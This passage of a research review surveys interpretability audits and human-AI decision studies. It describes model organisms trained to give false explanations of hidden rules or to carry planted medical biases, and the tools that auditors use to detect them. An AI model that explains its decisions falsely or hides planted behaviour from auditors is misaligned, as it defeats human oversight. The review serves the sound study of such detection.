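Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". People had similar trouble with small classifiers. A program could detect traces of a planted fault in the heatmaps, but people usually couldn't. A more capable agent might narrow the gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by 2026 standards.

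### When the model's own explanation is enough

A white-box tool can seem useful merely because nobody asked the model the right question. To address this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled what models would reveal about themselves. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled fields. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant fields, and some were not trained to explain their decisions.

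The auditor saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict 90 more. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Information given to the auditor | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's own explanations | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
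| Plus gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked best. When they were false or missing, the two gradient-based attribution methods added about 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing (which produces attribution graphs) gave no reliable benefit. An auditor can't tell from the table which of the three cases applies, but gradients helped in all of them, which is a reason to use them as well when an explanation might be false.

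The successful methods are closely related to those that produce heatmaps for small classifiers. To see why they did better, Zhong and colleagues measured what made a tool's scores vary from field to field. Whether a field was in the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation with relevance patching, but about 2% with the logit lens. The identity of the field accounted for 47% of the variation with the logit lens. For example, the logit lens might give "colour" a high score in every model because colour is in the input, even if it doesn't affect the decision.

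Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add for an ideal auditor. Let D be the decisions already seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Then

gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) ).

I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If the tool only repeats what the model's truthful explanation has already revealed, both I and the gain are zero. A tool never lowers an ideal auditor's accuracy, because the auditor can ignore useless output, but real auditors can do worse with a tool, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with honesty steering.

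The gains from gradients are also modest when compared with the results of an ordinary program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples. It scored between 76.3% and 78.5%, about the same as plain gradients, but it had the advantage of searching only decision trees, which was the correct type of rule. The experiment also used one small model and clearly labelled fields, which made the task much easier than finding a vague tendency in a large model.

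### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on prompts taken mostly from real conversations. One AI agent picks out surprising replies and tests possible causes by editing the prompt and collecting new replies.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum, which has two inputs, "max" and "min". The function picks a whole number from 0 to one below max and then adds min, so inputs of 10 and 2 give a result between 2 and 11. In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma said the result was between 2 and 9. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The names had apparently caused the error, and the agent found this without reading the model's activations.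 A full investigation of this kind costs about $2.

Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test three tools: activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. A second agent read the original conversation and judged how likely it was that a given edit would change the behaviour. It could consult one of the tools up to five times, or none. Edits that changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points counted as effective, and those that changed it by 15 or less counted as ineffective. The researchers left out everything in between. These are the AUC scores on 1,294 edits for Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing:

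| Predicting agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the agents' predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did an overnight run in which another AI agent tried to improve the prompts and settings. All three predicting agents were much more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5, so weak auditors are unlikely to explain this result.

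The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the cause for only three of the 479 effective edits. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predicting agent concluded that Gemma had chosen the name for its fame, so it wrongly expected that changing the default would make no difference.

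A developer with access to the model can answer these questions without an interpretability tool, by making the edit. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the test as a stand-in for questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model's unstated suspicion that it was being tested influenced its reply. If a tool fails on questions with known answers, there is less reason to trust it on the harder ones. But the harder questions may differ in important ways, because the test was designed so that an edit to the prompt was enough to explain every behaviour.

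The experiment also excluded steering, the method Anthropic relied on most in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering changes the model's internals, so allowing it would have come close to running the test whose result the agent was supposed to predict.

### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Critics of auditing games point out that planted behaviours may be unlike real ones, which could make white-box tools look better than they are. Karvonen and colleagues note that narrow training often leaves a concept active in the model even when it is unrelated to the current conversation. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can look at which concepts are active just before the model replies and pick out any that nobody has mentioned. This doesn't work for the randomNum error, because its cause was visible in the prompt.

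Training can also damage a model in ways that change an audit's result. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the models from *Pando*. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) These models had kept only 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality and 46.7% of its score for how natural its written reasoning was. When the researchers planted the same rules again by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the scores improved. The logit lens became more useful on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most. It may therefore have failed in *Pando* partly because training had damaged the test models.

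Wang and colleagues then built 163 models whose answers to medical questions were biased by the patient's race, gender or age. An AI auditor tried to identify the bias, and a second model scored its answer from 1 to 5. All three white-box tools in this experiment helped the auditor identify racial bias, but steering lowered its average score for age bias by 0.21. Without white-box tools, the auditor's success was closely correlated with how often the biased model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

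These results don't show that more realistic models would favour white-box tools. The activations of models with racial bias revealed more about the bias when the models had kept more medical knowledge, but those of models with gender bias revealed less when chat quality was better. Wang and colleagues also stress that these are correlations, so something else about the training could have affected both the models' abilities and the audit results. At the least, researchers should try a tool on models trained in several different ways before recommending it, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

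### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

An auditor who already knows what to look for needs a detector, and the obvious baseline is a linear probe. In theory, a sparse autoencoder could improve the probe by giving it a handful of meaningful features to use instead of thousands of raw activations. The probe would then have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns, so it should work better on unfamiliar data.

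In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding probes on sparse autoencoder features to a developer's options would improve results on 113 classification tasks. Their hypothetical developer tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. With plenty of data, the developer chose such a probe on 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding the probes also didn't help when training examples were few or the classes were very unequal in size. In a direct comparison on data with wrong labels, the probes did no better than logistic regression on the raw activations.

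The features could be unreliable on unfamiliar data. One feature had an AUC of 0.99 at recognising English sentences that contained the phrase "living room", but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature mainly responded to the English words, although it had seemed to represent a concept.

Autoencoders revealed faults in two datasets. One feature showed that many sentences marked as grammatical in a popular dataset were ungrammatical. Another led to the discovery that AI-written texts in a second dataset tended to end with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that ordinary logistic regression could reveal the same faults. Several times, their early results had favoured the autoencoders until they put equal effort into the simpler method.

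In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on a practical problem, detecting users with harmful intentions. They trained probes on prompts that included some known tricks for getting round a model's refusals, then tested them on prompts with different tricks. The linear probe was almost perfect even on the new prompts. No single autoencoder feature matched it. Probes that combined five or more features nearly matched it but still did worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better.

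When the developer has labelled examples of what to detect, this comparison is evidence against decomposing the activations into features first. An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, and a probe on its features can't use any information it loses. The comparison isn't evidence against looking inside models, because a linear probe also uses activations.

The usual quality scores for autoencoders may not warn developers of such problems. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how interpretable the features are, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The researchers also made artificial activations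 from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

### The pragmatic approach and its critics

After its experiment and several similar results from other groups, the DeepMind team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It had invested heavily in them, partly because it hoped to find a complete list of the concepts a model uses. The team now doubts that current autoencoders come close to producing such a list, or that one exists.

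The team calls the alternative pragmatic. Researchers choose a task that matters to people with no interest in interpretability, such as catching harmful requests, and compare their tool with the best simple method. An incomplete understanding of the model is acceptable if it helps with the task. This is close to the standard Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed for explanations in 2017. The team still recommends autoencoders for exploring unexplained failures.

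Marks agreed with much of this but thought the probing experiment was a poor test. He argued that even an autoencoder that found every concept perfectly might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that depends on few concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better. He also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability if the developer only uses its score. He thinks the result suggests that this task never needed interpretability, and that this is worse news for the field than one tool failing. A DeepMind researcher replied that failing at a useful task still counts against autoencoders if people justify them by their usefulness.

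Marks expects interpretability to be most useful when nobody can collect data that separates good behaviour from bad. For example, a model that guesses people's occupations from their biographies might rely on their gender. A developer with no examples labelled by gender could still find the model features whose labels are about gender and remove them. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well on this task. Marks accepts that this makes the experiment less impressive, though he thinks the argument holds for harder cases. One respondent doubted that such cases would come up often, because a developer could spend the same effort on collecting the missing data. The disagreement is partly about future models, whose misbehaviour may be much harder to capture in a dataset.

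### Discovery rather than detection

Supporters often say these tools are mainly useful for suggesting ideas, which the auditor then checks by other means. On this view, most of the experiments above hold the tools to too high a standard. A tool that is wrong half the time would be a poor detector, but it could still be useful if the auditor can rule out the false leads with little effort.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four published cases, including three of Anthropic's diagnoses: the replies in Russian, the calculator's wrong answer and the triangle whose area the model gave as 48. The fourth was the planned rhyme in the couplet about a carrot. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models that had finished training before the cases were published, and asked for five possible explanations. For every case, the published cause was among a model's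 first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. For the Russian replies, the older model listed the faulty training data first in 9 of 10 attempts.

This weakens the strongest of Anthropic's cases, because a developer could have got the right idea by describing the problem to a chatbot. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, and the details they chose may have made guessing easier. A developer would also have to check the three guesses, though that would have been simple for the Russian replies.

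Guessing of this kind only works once somebody has noticed something odd. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test doesn't cover using these tools to scan large numbers of conversations for problems nobody has noticed, which is how Anthropic used sparse autoencoders while training Claude Opus 4.8. To measure uplift from this kind of scanning, a developer could give one team conversations flagged by an autoencoder and another team the same number flagged by a language model that reads only the text, then count the real faults each team finds.

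## Do explanations improve decisions made with AI advice?

A loan officer has to decide whether to follow a model's recommendation on each application. An explanation helps only if the officer makes better decisions with it than with the recommendation alone.

### Right advice, wrong advice and reliance

Reliance means following a model's recommendation in the final decision. Overreliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Performance is complementary when a person and a model do better together than either does alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue that experiments should aim for complementary performance, because otherwise the better of the two could decide alone with no loss in performance.

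For a task with two options, such as granting or refusing a loan, the share of correct final decisions is

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

Here p is the model's accuracy, a is the share of its correct advice that the person follows, and b is the share of its wrong advice that the person follows. The first term counts the correct recommendations that the person accepts, and the second counts the wrong ones that the person rejects. (With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer.)

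Suppose the bank's model is right about 80% of applications, so p = 0.8.

| What the officer sees | Correct advice followed (a) | Wrong advice followed (b) | All advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 90% | 70% | 86% | 78% |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 95% | 90% | 94% | 78% |
| Advice with an explanation that helps him tell right from wrong | 95% | 50% | 86% | 86% |

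The persuasive explanation raises reliance from 86% to 94% but doesn't change accuracy, because out of 100 applications the officer accepts four more correct recommendations and four more wrong ones. With the explanation in the last row, he follows no more recommendations than he did without an explanation, but he rejects more of the wrong ones and fewer of the correct ones. His accuracy is then 86%, compared with 80% for the model alone.

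How often a person follows AI advice is a poor measure of the quality of their decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. If a model is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows two-thirds of its recommendations, the person's accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third they reject.

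Many experiments have compared people who receive explained advice with people who receive no advice. An officer who scores 65% unaided would gain 13 points from advice with the persuasive explanation, but he would gain as much from the advice alone. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers need a third group who see the advice without an explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) tested all three groups on two real datasets. The model's predictions generally made people more accurate, but the evidence for an additional benefit from explanations was inconclusive. Most participants were well below perfect accuracy, so they had room to improve.

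Even the right comparison can make an explanation look more helpful than it is when the model is more accurate than the person. If the explanation impressed the officer so much that he followed every recommendation, his accuracy would rise from 78% to 80%. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations often raise accuracy by making people trust the model whether or not it is right. The bank could get the same 80% by letting the model decide, and if the model were less accurate than the officer, the same trust would lower his accuracy.

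### Seeing how a model prices apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who can read a model directly notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw a version with eight. For each version, half the participants saw the multipliers (the "clear" model) and half saw only the inputs and the prediction (the "black box"). A fifth group had no model. Everybody saw all eight features of every apartment, and the two versions' rounded predictions agreed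 on nearly all the apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Each practiced on ten apartments whose true prices were revealed, then went through twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the clear model with two features guessed its predictions best. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the black box with eight features, even though following it would have helped. People who saw any version of the model made smaller errors than people who saw none, but larger errors than the model itself.

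The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the model's multipliers, including the one that caused this error, still gave estimates closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw a black box did.

The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price. They could compare the estimates only with those of people who had no model, which were lower. The other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real. People with a model estimated its price less accurately than people without one.

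A second experiment with 750 new participants used prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, in case the New York prices had confused people. The results were similar.

The later experiments suggest that participants with the clear model had too much to look at and failed to notice the odd layout. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, then revised their estimates with its help. Those who saw a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the extra bathrooms. In the fourth, the disadvantage of the clear model almost disappeared for participants who saw a message saying that an apartment was unusual, but remained for those who saw no message. The clear model with eight features, which put the most information on the screen, also produced the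 largest errors on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the effect of the message.

These results suggest that a readable model may not be enough to improve decisions. They also matter for how researchers evaluate explanations, because predicting a model's output is one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's simplified substitutes for a real task. Participants got better at this substitute but no better at estimating prices. However, they were members of the public doing an unfamiliar job, with a few minutes to use the model. An estate agent who used the same eight multipliers every day might learn to spot the bathroom problem.

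### When person and model are equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues tabulated earlier studies that seemed to show explanations helping people. In these studies, people did better with explained advice than on their own, but the model alone would have done better still. Four of the results are below.

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person and model together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
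| Predicting income category, accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition, accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating apartment prices, average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When a model is this much better than the person, the person has few chances to correct it, and blind trust works well. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the two were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two of them, each person judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The model classified 84% of the reviews correctly, and in pilot tests unaided people classified 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews correctly. The third task was 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Each question had four answer choices, and the model answered 65%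 of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for people.

One group in each task worked alone. Another saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, given as a percentage chance that the recommendation was right. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most supported the model's answer and, in some groups, words that supported the opposite answer too. LIME chose the words in most of these groups, and one of the researchers chose them in another. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote short arguments in ordinary language. Participants learned after every question whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus for scoring higher than they could by copying the model.

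In all three tasks, people with advice were more accurate than either the model or unaided people. On beer reviews, those who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for unaided people. Explanations did not increase the gain. People who also saw LIME's highlights for the model's answer scored 88%. With about 100 people in each group, a benefit of more than a percentage point is unlikely. The results were similar for books and for the LSAT, and explanations written by the researchers did no better than LIME's.

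The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Both a and b rose, much as in the middle row of the loan example. Book reviews were partly an exception, because people who saw the highlights did 5% better on the model's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants may have learned from them to take the model less seriously.

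The comparison group in this experiment saw the model's confidence as well as its advice. This made the test of explanations stricter, but still fair, because most models can produce a confidence score with almost no extra computation. An explanation that adds nothing to that score is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. A few participants said that the highlights helped them read faster, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure.

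Jakubik and colleagues found a similar rise in overreliance in a small pilot study of lending. They showed 121 people twelve applications from a real loan platform, with advice that was right for eight and wrong for four. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw how much each feature influenced the model's predictions in general, and a third saw the profit or loss that the model predicted from lending and from refusing. The third group followed the advice more often than the other two, especially when it was wrong, and tended to be worse at telling right advice from wrong.

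Each group had only about 40 people, and Jakubik and colleagues present the results as preliminary. The "correct" decisions were also based on estimates of what each loan would have earned, since nobody can observe the result of a refused loan. But the study suggests that overreliance isn't limited to explanations that highlight words. A forecast of a $900 loss gives a lender a vivid reason to refuse, but it comes from the same model that may be wrong about the applicant.

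### Following the model in the wrong cases

In the first row of the loan example, the officer appears to rely on the model both too little and too much. He scores 78% when he could score 80% by following every recommendation, but he also follows 70% of the model's wrong recommendations. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, attribute this contradiction to the usual idea of appropriate reliance, which is to follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The officer doesn't know which recommendations are right, so he can only be expected to follow the model when the available information makes it more likely to be right than his own judgement.

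Guo and colleagues define reliance using only the cases where the two disagree:

reliance = P(final decision = model's advice | model's advice ≠ person's own judgement).

They leave out cases where the person's own judgment matches the model's, because following the model doesn't change the decision there. They then split a person's losses into those from following the model too often or too rarely overall and those from following it in the wrong cases.

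Suppose the officer and the model disagree about 100 applications. The model is usually right about salaried applicants, and the officer is usually right about the self-employed.

| | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 60 | 40 |
| Model right | 48 | 12 |
| Officer right | 12 | 28 |

A decision-maker who doesn't look at the individual applications does best by always following the model, which gives 60 correct decisions. An ideal decision-maker who knew these figures would follow the model for salaried applicants and the officer for the self-employed, which gives 48 + 28 = 76. Knowing when to follow each one therefore adds 16 correct decisions.

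The officer follows the model 70 times, 50 times for salaried applicants and 20 times for the self-employed. Within each group, he does no better than chance at picking the cases where the model is right. He makes 62 correct decisions. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the model exactly 70 times would make 72. If R is the ideal score, R₀ the score of the best fixed policy, Rₘ the ideal score at the officer's own level of reliance, and B the officer's actual score, then

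reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀) = (76 − 72) / 16 = 25%

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀) = (72 − 62) / 16 = 62.5%.

He gets only two of the 16 available decisions. A general warning to trust the model less could help him get at most four more. To get the other ten, he would have to learn which applications the model handles well.

Guo and colleagues applied this analysis to the LSAT task. People followed the model somewhat more often than an ideal decision-maker would, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. All the groups scored better than the best fixed policy but obtained only a small part of the possible gain. None of the explanations significantly reduced either kind of loss.

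The ideal score in this analysis is probably too high, because it is calculated as if the decision-maker already knew the patterns in the experiment's data. Guo and colleagues repeated the calculation with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions.

They also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. The model was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained hardly anything from the human judgements, so no explanation could have produced much complementary performance. People had a smaller discrimination loss when they were told how accurate the model was than when they were shown a heatmap.

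In theory, an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already knows how often the model is right in each kind of case. It can help only people who don't know this or can't work it out in time. Guo and colleagues suggest giving people that information more directly. A loan officer, for example, needs to know that the model tends to misjudge self-employed applicants, whereas LIME and SHAP describe how it reached its answer.

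### What the meta-analyses found

Individual experiments use different tasks, models and people, so a single negative result could be due to how that experiment was designed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision.

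Effects were measured with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
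| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better at their tasks with AI than without it, but on average the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The first result matters most where the law or safety requires a person to decide. It may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers found signs that experiments showing such gains were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the second result.

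The last two rows show that how well people do with a model depends heavily on their skill relative to the model's. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The model was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photographs of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the model, likely because people who know a subject well can also tell when advice about it is wrong.

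Neither explanations nor showing the model's confidence made a significant difference to either outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers should perhaps give explanations less attention and study how to divide the work between people and AI. This goes slightly beyond their evidence, because they compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and the two sets may differ in many other ways. The results also varied enormously, and there were too few experiments to test whether explanations help with some kinds of AI and harm with others. Bansal's experiment made direct comparisons, so it is better evidence that the explanations themselves added nothing there, though it covers far fewer tasks.

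Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. Their analysis suggests that the average combines different results from studies that told participants the right answer after each case (outcome feedback) and studies that didn't. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave this feedback. The table compares the person and AI together with the better of the two alone.

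| Experiments with explanations | Number of effects | Average effect (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues propose that people can use explanations once they have had a chance to learn which ones accompany wrong advice. An officer who repeatedly sees "short employment history" listed as the reason for advice that turns out to be wrong could start to doubt the model whenever that reason appears.

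The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The interval for experiments with feedback includes zero, and none of the 74 studies assigned feedback to some participants and not others. The few studies that gave feedback may also have had better-matched tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each characteristic that Vaccaro's team had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same, but these adjustments can't account for characteristics that nobody recorded. In Bansal's experiment, participants received feedback after every question and achieved complementary performance, but they did so equally well without explanations.

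Feedback is also harder to arrange at work than in an experiment. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Why stated trust is a poor substitute

Many studies ask people whether they trust a model or find its explanations useful, which is much easier than measuring their decisions, but the answers can differ from how people behave. In Bansal's experiment, 70% of people who received the researchers' own explanations of beer reviews rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. For LSAT questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. In neither task did people with explanations make significantly better decisions than those who saw only the AI's confidence.

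The first apartment experiment found the same kind of mismatch. People who saw the clear model with two features were more confident in its predictions than people who saw the black box with eight, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their own estimates were no closer to the predictions. The difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment, so the effect may not be stable. The data scientists who praised their charts but missed the peak at age 38 similarly overestimated their own understanding.

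Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, explain why measures of trust and reliance can give different results. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behavior. An officer may distrust the model but follow it anyway because he is busy or expects trouble if he overrules it. Another may trust it highly because it usually agrees with him, but that doesn't show he can spot its mistakes.

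A trust rating also summarises a person's view of the whole model, but good decisions depend on judging which recommendations to follow. In the loan example, the persuasive explanation would probably increase the officer's trust, while the explanation that improved his decisions might lower it because he would notice more of the model's errors. A bank that used trust ratings to choose between them could easily pick the worse explanation.

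Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, published since 2018, that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Even these experiments used different measures. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, and eight reported underreliance. About half used two newer measures that also account for what people thought before they saw the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the right answer when the model is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the model is wrong.

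These measures capture information that a and b cannot. For example, an officer might first decide 100 applications alone and may change his mind after seeing the model's advice.

| | Model right (80 applications) | Model wrong (20 applications) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right before seeing advice | 70 | 8 |
| Officer right after seeing advice | 72 | 6 |

His final decisions match 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, so a is 90% and b is 70%, as in the first row of the loan example, and his accuracy is again 78%. But he was already right 78% of the time before he saw any advice. The advice led him to correct two mistakes and give up two right answers. If he never gives up a right answer that matches the model's recommendation, his relative AI reliance is 2 out of 10, or 20%, and his relative self-reliance is 6 out of 8, or 75%. The high value of a suggests that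 he relied heavily on the model, but he had mostly reached the same answers on his own.

Researchers can calculate these figures only if they ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments did so at least some of the time. Answering first may change how people behave. In the third apartment experiment, people who had first made their own estimates were better at correcting the clear model's mistakes. If software displays a recommendation as soon as the officer opens a file, he has no chance to think first, so such experiments could underestimate overreliance at work.

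According to the review, the most common kinds of explanation, which score features or show similar examples, had no effect on appropriate reliance. Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments had no expertise in the task, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated model instead of a real one.

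## Why do explanations often fail to improve decisions, and when do they succeed?

Lists of feature weights rarely help people decide which advice to reject, but other kinds of explanation have done better in a few experiments. Researchers have suggested several reasons why explanations fail. An explanation may not let a person check the answer, or checking may take too much work. People may also treat any explanation as a sign of competence, or the explanation may conflict with what they already know. Each account predicts when an explanation should help, so experiments can test it.

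### Checking an answer without solving the problem

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the model's answer is correct. Its main example is a model that determines whether a maze has a route to the exit. A person told only that a route exists must either trust the model or search the maze. If the model also draws the route, the person can follow it to check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching.

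Feature weights don't offer this kind of check. Suppose the loan model recommends a refusal and lists a short employment history as the main reason. That reason may accurately describe the model's calculation, but the officer still doesn't know whether the applicant would repay. Fok and Weld point out that whether a model's reason is sensible doesn't determine whether its recommendation is correct. An officer who spots a bad reason may therefore reject a correct recommendation. Even if he avoids that mistake, he has to assess the application from the beginning, so he saves no time.

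Highlighting text that supports a model's answer can help readers check some answers but not others. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can quickly confirm it. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence of praise, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, which may be scathing.

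Perfect checking would make even a poor model useful. Let p be the model's accuracy and h the person's accuracy alone, on a task with many possible answers. If the person accepts every right answer from the model and solves the problem alone whenever the model is wrong, then

accuracy = p + (1 − p)h.

Fok and Weld give the example of sorting images into 1,000 categories with a model that is right only 10% of the time. A person who scores 80% alone would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with the model's help. The combined accuracy is higher than either the person's or the model's as long as both are above 0% and below 100%. The formula assumes that the person does as well on the model's mistakes as on other cases.

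To test their hypothesis against published work, Fok and Weld classified 29 results. They judged that the explanation let people check the answer in five, and in all five they recorded complementary performance, meaning that people and the model together did better than either alone. They recorded it in only three of the other 24. In those three, people also achieved complementary performance when they saw only the model's recommendation and confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

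This close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Fok and Weld judged studies that had already reported their results. One of the five is the maze research described below. Its accuracy finding rests on a comparison with people who saw the advice alone, which is a less demanding test than complementary performance.

They also make testable predictions. Suppose a person wants to know which of three exits from a maze is closest, and the model draws a path to the one it recommends. This shouldn't help much, because the person knows nothing about the other two. Drawing the shortest path to all three should help. But if any exit has more than one route, the person still has to trust that no shorter path exists.

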